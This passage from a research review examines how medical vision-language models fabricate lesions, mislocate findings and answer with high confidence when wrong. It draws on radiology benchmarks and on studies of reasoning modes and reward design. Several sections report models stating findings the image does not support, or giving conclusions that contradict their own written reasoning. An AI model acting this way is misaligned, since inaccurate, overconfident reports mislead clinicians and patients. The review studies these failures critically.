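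Models that decline more don't always fabricate less. *Confident but Unreliable* (2026) tested six models on brain MRI. Gemma-4-12B had the best multiple-choice accuracy and declined most often when the image was not a brain (75% of cases), but it also had the second-highest rate of fabricated findings on inputs that didn't support them (12.7%). If guessing were the main cause of fabrication, the model that declined most would probably fabricate least, though six models are too few to settle this.

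The prompt also has a large effect. Wang and colleagues covered the lesion in 200 skin photographs, and MedGemma still gave a diagnosis for 88% of them. When they asked it to describe the visible features before deciding, the share fell to 28%. In *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026), which uses text-only medical questions, adding an option to abstain affected models more than altering the question did. Some fabrications may therefore occur because the test requires a diagnosis, and developers could reduce these by changing the prompt, without retraining the model.

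The closest evidence on training comes from *Separating Capability from Confidence* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained Qwen3-VL and MedGemma 1.5 on medical image questions with a reward for correct answers in the right format. After training, the models' stated confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers were correct. A classifier using the models' internal states predicted correctness substantially better, so those states contained information about reliability that the stated confidence didn't reflect. But the study doesn't compare this reward with one that gives credit for declining to answer, so it can't show that the reward caused the mismatch.

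*HumblePRM* (2026) changed the reward, but for general images rather than medical ones. It scored each step of a model's reasoning, including whether the model acknowledged that a scene was ambiguous. A small Qwen model trained this way declined to answer more often on ambiguous images, and its accuracy on clear images was roughly the same as after training on final answers alone. A similar experiment in radiology would train two copies of one model, only one with a penalty for wrong answers, and compare how many false findings they report on normal X-rays. Until someone runs that experiment, the claim that rewarding guesses causes models to fabricate findings in medical images remains an untested argument.

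## Whether reasoning models make fewer of these errors

A reasoning model's intermediate steps can correct a first misreading of the image or build on it. Developers also usually train these models by rewarding correct final answers, and Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of reward leads models to guess. Most studies of whether reasoning helps count only wrong answers or wrong diagnoses, so a better score doesn't necessarily mean fewer fabricated findings or location errors.

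### One model with reasoning on and off

Comparing a reasoning model with a different model can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two also differ in their training and in how they process images. A better test is to ask one model the same questions with its reasoning on and off. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking the Thinking Mode of Multimodal Large Language Models in Clinical Tasks*, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Seed1.5-VL, a model from ByteDance, where several of the researchers work. The models answered 1,192 yes/no questions and 1,053 open questions from VQA-RAD. They also wrote captions for 2,000 images from ROCOv2, a public collection of captioned radiology images. A language model graded the open answers and the captions.

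| Score out of 100 | Seed1.5-VL, off | Seed1.5-VL, on | Gemini 2.5 Flash, off | Gemini 2.5 Flash, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 75.9 | 76.0 | 72.1 | 72.9 |
| Open questions | 51.5 | 51.6 | 46.7 | 46.2 |
| Reference concepts named in the caption | 46.3 | 47.4 | 46.6 | 47.6 |
| Caption quality | 36.5 | 37.8 | 34.7 | 37.1 |

Reasoning changed no score by more than 2.4 points. Hong and colleagues conclude from the larger gains in captioning that reasoning helps more as tasks get harder. But the caption scores are the least reliable, since the grading model matched human experts only 70% of the time.

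The study provides little evidence about fabricated findings. The concept score counts how many reference concepts a caption includes, so it doesn't penalize false ones. About half of the yes/no questions asked whether something was present in the image, where a wrong "yes" would be a false finding, but Hong and colleagues don't report wrong "yes" and wrong "no" answers separately. Questions about position were the largest group of open questions, at 29%. Reasoning gave no consistent advantage on most types of open question, and Hong and colleagues name only questions about the organ system as an exception.

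The models also reasoned only briefly. Seed1.5-VL averaged 75 tokens of reasoning on a yes/no question, and Gemini averaged 381. When the researchers told Seed1.5-VL to think carefully before writing a caption, it averaged 142 tokens. A model that reasons for thousands of tokens might gain more.

Reasoning made the answers less stable. Hong and colleagues asked each yes/no question three times. Gemini gave the same answer all three times on 87.1% of the questions without reasoning and 78.3% with reasoning. Seed1.5-VL's figure fell by less than a percentage point.

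### More reasoning on hard cases

In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort on 50 difficult X-ray, CT and MRI images. Two radiologists picked images that each had a single diagnosis a reader could make from the image alone. GPT-5 scored 25% at low effort, 25% at medium and 26% at high, while its average response time rose from 10 to 66 seconds.

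A rise of one point on 50 cases is half a case, which is possible because the researchers gave half marks for partly correct diagnoses. With so few cases, the test could easily have missed a real gain of five points. The test also had no run without reasoning, because GPT-5 reasons even at low effort. The paper lists an output limit of 512 tokens, but this probably didn't restrict the reasoning, because GPT-5 took six times as long at high effort.

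### Naming bones on X-rays

The largest reported gain from reasoning comes from a test with a weaker design. In *Comparative evaluation of radiological anatomy knowledge and accuracy*, Sivri, Ozden and colleagues (2026) numbered 196 structures on 30 X-ray images from a teaching atlas. They asked three models for the standard anatomical name of each structure, first in "normal" and then in "thinking" mode.

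| Model | Normal | Thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 60.7% | 77.6% | +16.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.7% | 85.7% | +3.0 |
| Grok 4 | 47.4% | 49.5% | +2.1 |

ChatGPT-5 named 33 more structures correctly with reasoning. That gain is too large to be chance, but the other two could be. Gemini's figures may not compare reasoning with no reasoning, because according to Hong and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning cannot be turned off. Sivri and colleagues describe the two modes as prompting strategies, each with its own prompt, so part of ChatGPT-5's gain may come from the different wording.

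This test offers some evidence on whether reasoning makes models rely less on textbook knowledge. In the wrist, models sometimes listed the small bones in their textbook order instead of identifying the marked ones. ChatGPT-5 in normal mode answered "scaphoid" and "lunate", the first two bones in the usual list, when the numbers marked the trapezoid and the capitate. Thinking mode reduced these errors in ChatGPT-5 by about 40%, but that figure rests on very few answers, because this kind of error affected only about four of the 24 hand and wrist questions. The test can't measure fabricated findings, because every number marks a real structure, or localisation, because the numbers show the model where to look.

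Reasoning made ChatGPT-5 less consistent, as it did Gemini 2.5 Flash. When the researchers repeated the test two weeks later, agreement between ChatGPT-5's two sets of answers was 0.70 in normal mode and 0.54 in thinking mode, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 stayed above 0.94 in both modes.

### Why reasoning does better on text

Reasoning has helped much more consistently with written medical questions. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim et al., 2025) found that prompting models to reason step by step significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of comparisons. The tasks covered medical reasoning and retrieving biomedical literature, but not reading images.

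This result is compatible with the small gains on images. In a written case, the facts are in the text, and a model that works through them can find a contradiction or a faulty inference. If the model has misread an X-ray, its reasoning starts from a false fact, and further reasoning can't correct it unless the model extracts something new from the image. Reasoning could still improve a diagnosis, which also takes knowledge and inference, even if the model doesn't read the image more accurately.

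In Wang and colleagues' experiment with completely covered skin lesions, MedGemma gave far fewer unsupported diagnoses when it had to describe the visible features before diagnosing. However, noticing that a lesion is hidden is easier than correcting a misread shadow.

### Training a model to reason

Reasoning could also change how much a model depends on the image. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. One had no medical training. The other two were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards reasoning that leads to a correct answer. One was trained on 23,000 text-only medical questions, and the other on questions with images. All three wrote out their reasoning in the test, so the study compares kinds of training rather than models with and without reasoning.

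The researchers took 100 questions each from VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA (microscope images) and PMC-VQA (mixed). They asked each question with the correct image, with a blank one and with a random one from the same set.

| Version | Correct | Answer changed with the random image | Visual claim, but same answer with the random image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical training | 56.5% | 48.2% | 38% |
| Trained on written questions | 56.2% | 50.0% | 40% |
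| Trained on questions with images | 58.8% | 39.8% | 43% |

After training on questions with images, the model answered nine more of 400 questions correctly, a gain that could be chance. Its answers also came to depend less on which image it received. 34 fewer answers changed when the model was given a different image, and that drop is harder to attribute to chance.

The last column is what Zafar and colleagues call the hallucinated visual reasoning rate:

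$$\text{HVRR}=P(\text{visual claim and }a_{\text{real}}=a_{\text{random}})$$

*a* is the model's final answer with the real or the random image. A visual claim is any statement in the reasoning that uses visual language, such as "irregular" or "left", and adds something the question didn't mention. The rate is a share of all answers. Among answers that contained a visual claim, 54.5% stayed the same in the untrained version and 60.9% in the version trained with images.

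Despite its name, this rate doesn't count fabricated findings. Suppose a model correctly writes that the ribs on an X-ray are intact and answers that there is no fracture. If the random replacement image also shows no fracture, the same answer is still correct, but the measure counts the first response as hallucinated. Lotfinia and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing replacement images for which they knew the correct answer.

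The VQA-RAD figures don't fit well with Zafar and colleagues' description of their results as a collapse in visual grounding. After training with images, substituting a random image changed the model's answer on only 29 of the 100 questions, down from 43, but it lowered accuracy by 17 points, up from 9. If every change was between a right answer and a wrong one, as it must be on yes/no questions, the 43 and 29 changes can be split as follows.

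| VQA-RAD, 100 questions | No medical training | Trained with images |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the real image, wrong with the random one | 26 | 23 |
| Wrong with the real image, right with the random one | 17 | 6 |
| Answers changed | 43 | 29 |

On this reading, the correct image helped the trained model almost as often as before and misled it much less often. Part of the apparent loss of grounding would then come from the model giving fewer haphazard answers. Zafar and colleagues instead attribute the larger drop in accuracy to better shortcuts in the text, but a shortcut in the text alone can't explain the drop, because the text stays the same when the image changes.

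The results on PMC-VQA further support their argument. The training questions with images came from this set, and training raised the model's blank-image accuracy on it from 29% to 48%. The model had evidently learned to answer many of these questions without the image. On the other three sets, its blank-image accuracy stayed the same or fell. The version trained on text-only questions also changed its answers about as often as the untrained model. Both results suggest that the harm comes more from rewarding answers to image questions that the text gives away than from training a model to reason.

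A model can give a conclusion that its own written reasoning doesn't support. In one example, the researchers asked whether the liver was normal but supplied a chest X-ray instead of the abdominal CT. The version trained on written questions stated that a chest X-ray doesn't show the liver in detail, then described the liver as normal in size with no obvious abnormal density. The version trained with images stated the same limitation and did not call the liver normal.

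### Japanese board examinations

Researchers at the University of Tokyo Hospital have tested successive models on the examination that Japanese radiologists take after at least five years of training. The questions aren't public, which lowers the chance that a model was trained on them. Hirano, Miki and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models*, gave eight models 233 questions with and without their images. The table covers the five best models.

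| Model | Reasoning model | Correct without images | Correct with images | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | 129 | 141 | 12 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 138 | 155 | 17 |
| o4-mini | Yes | 151 | 163 | 12 |
| o3 | Yes | 156 | 168 | 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 137 | 162 | 25 |

Only the gains of GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were statistically significant. Hirano and colleagues suggest that o3 may rely heavily on text when it chooses an answer. But o3's gain of 12 questions was not clearly smaller than GPT-4.5's, and its lack of statistical significance isn't evidence that the images had no effect.

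The four OpenAI models in the table allow the fairest comparison, because one company released them all within three months. The two reasoning models gained no more from the images than the other two. They did better mainly because they answered more questions correctly from the text. o3 answered 18 more questions correctly than GPT-4.5 without images, and 13 more with them. Hirano and colleagues say they can't tell whether such differences come from reasoning or from greater knowledge.

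In the version without images, the prompt told the models that they would get no images. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scores lower under a similar instruction than when the image is simply missing. If the same is true of the models in the Japanese study, their gains from the images are overstated.

The follow-up by Miki, Hirano and colleagues (2026), *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination*, covers three models from November 2025 and includes Gemini 2.5 Pro again for comparison. It is the only study here that counts fabricated findings separately. Two radiologists rated how well each model described the images in 94 questions from the 2025 examination, then assigned one main error to each poorly rated answer.

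| Model | Correct without images (of 327) | Correct with images (of 327) | Fabricated lesion (of 94) | Wrong location or description (of 94) | Missed lesion (of 94) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 243 | 279 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 230 | 251 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 234 | 244 | 10 | 15 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 201 | 232 | 15 | 13 | 7 |

Fabricated lesions were the most common main error overall, even though the models were recent and mostly passed the examination. Gemini 3 Pro answered 83 of the 94 questions correctly but described a nonexistent lesion in at least seven answers. All the error counts are minimums, because the radiologists classified errors only in answers with poor descriptions and recorded only one error for each. They also counted wrong locations together with other wrong descriptions, so the study has no separate rate for location errors.

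Accuracy alone would not have shown some of these differences. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 both got 75 of the 94 questions right with images, but Claude fabricated lesions more often and GPT-5.1 misdescribed lesions more often. For a pregnant woman with a mass in her left ovary, GPT-5.1 chose the correct diagnosis but placed the mass on the right and didn't mention the nodule in its wall that made the case difficult.

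Adding images significantly improved the scores of three models, but not GPT-5.1's. Miki and colleagues had set GPT-5.1 to reason at medium effort, but that wasn't enough to make the images clearly useful. Its reasoning is off by default, so its rates in HalluCXR may describe the model without reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 reasons at length only on request, and the researchers don't list changing that setting. It probably answered without extended reasoning, yet it got 21 more questions right with the images, twice GPT-5.1's gain.

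Another test replaced the images with ones from other questions. Gemini 3 Pro's score fell from 83 to 65, below the 72 it scored with no images, so the wrong images misled it. GPT-5.1 fell from 75 to 69, and Claude from 75 to 71. Gemini 3 Pro's answers therefore depended more on the images than the other models' answers did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both reason, so adding reasoning can't explain the newer model's improvement. Gemini 3 Pro answered 47 more questions correctly with images and 42 more without them, so most of its gain came from answering better from text. The improvement in reading images shows more clearly in the number of fabricated lesions, which fell from 15 to 7.

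Miki and colleagues compared the models with five radiologists who had just passed the 2025 examination. The radiologists scored between 65% and 83%, below Gemini 3 Pro's 88%, but their scores are approximate because they reconstructed their answers from memory and notes three months later. The task is also easier for a model when it has multiple-choice options and a case history than when it has only an unlabelled image.

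### What the reasoning contains

RadLE removes both aids. In its main experiment, five models read the 50 images through their ordinary web interfaces with reasoning switched on, and had to name one specific diagnosis for each. GPT-5 scored 30%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 29%, o3 23%, Grok-4 12% and Claude Opus 4.1 1%, compared with 83% for qualified radiologists. The experiment included no model without reasoning, so the scores alone can't show whether reasoning helped.

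Datta and colleagues also read the reasoning and classified the mistakes. They separate under-detection (omitting a finding), over-detection (fabricating one) and mislocalisation from errors of interpretation, and add a category for conclusions that contradict the model's own description. They give examples from GPT-5 but don't count how often each error occurred.

In one case, the lower end of the left ureter bulged into the bladder. GPT-5 missed this and reported multiple cysts in both kidneys, although the kidneys were normal, which led it to diagnose polycystic kidney disease. This reading included an omission, a fabricated finding and a wrong diagnosis, but they would count as one error in an accuracy score. In another case, GPT-5 correctly identified a cyst in the central chest but failed to place it in the right atrium of the heart.

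In two other examples, GPT-5's written reasoning included correct observations that its final answer didn't reflect. For a patient with an underdeveloped thigh bone, the reasoning started from the assumption that both thigh bones were displaced, then mentioned signs of the correct diagnosis, but returned to that assumption. For a chest X-ray, it described over-inflated lungs but concluded that the image was normal. These are only selected examples, and the written steps may not show how the model reached its diagnosis.

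*Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports the team's November 2025 test of a newer model on the same images. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on the web and averaged 57% over three runs at its high reasoning setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 29%, also with reasoning, so most of the gain came from something other than the presence of reasoning. The newer model may have better reasoning, more knowledge, or better image perception. In the published example, Gemini 3 Pro correctly located an inflamed appendix, while GPT-5 had failed to identify the appendix and diagnosed a different bowel problem.

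The claim that Gemini 3 Pro surpassed trainees depends on a doubtful number. The original paper gives the trainees' overall accuracy as 45%, but also reports 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-ray. Those average about 56%, which would put the trainees ahead of Gemini's web result and level with its best one.

### Knowing when not to answer

The second version of the test, RadLE 2.0, has 200 cases and covers 16 models. It lets models answer "I don't know" and has them rate their confidence from 0 to 4. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a correct answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer at high confidence loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. A high-confidence answer therefore gains points on average only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. This scoring is close to what Kalai and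 colleagues propose.

Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points when scoring took confidence into account, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The gap was smaller on raw accuracy, where the strongest models came close to the radiologists and Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model. According to The Decoder, several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight and medical models attempted nearly every case and were often wrong.

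The maximum works out at 10 points per case. A model that gave 120 correct and 80 wrong diagnoses, all with full confidence, would score 400. If it instead answered "I don't know" in 40 of the cases it got wrong, it would score 800, more than any model in the test achieved. To do this, it would have to recognise which of its readings are unreliable, and more reasoning doesn't guarantee that.

RadLE 2.0 still scores only the diagnosis, so a model that declines to answer more often could rise in the ranking while inventing findings just as often in the cases it answers. The researchers have announced a full publication with an error taxonomy. If that publication counts each kind of error and compares the same model with reasoning on and off, it could show directly whether reasoning reduces fabricated findings and wrong locations.
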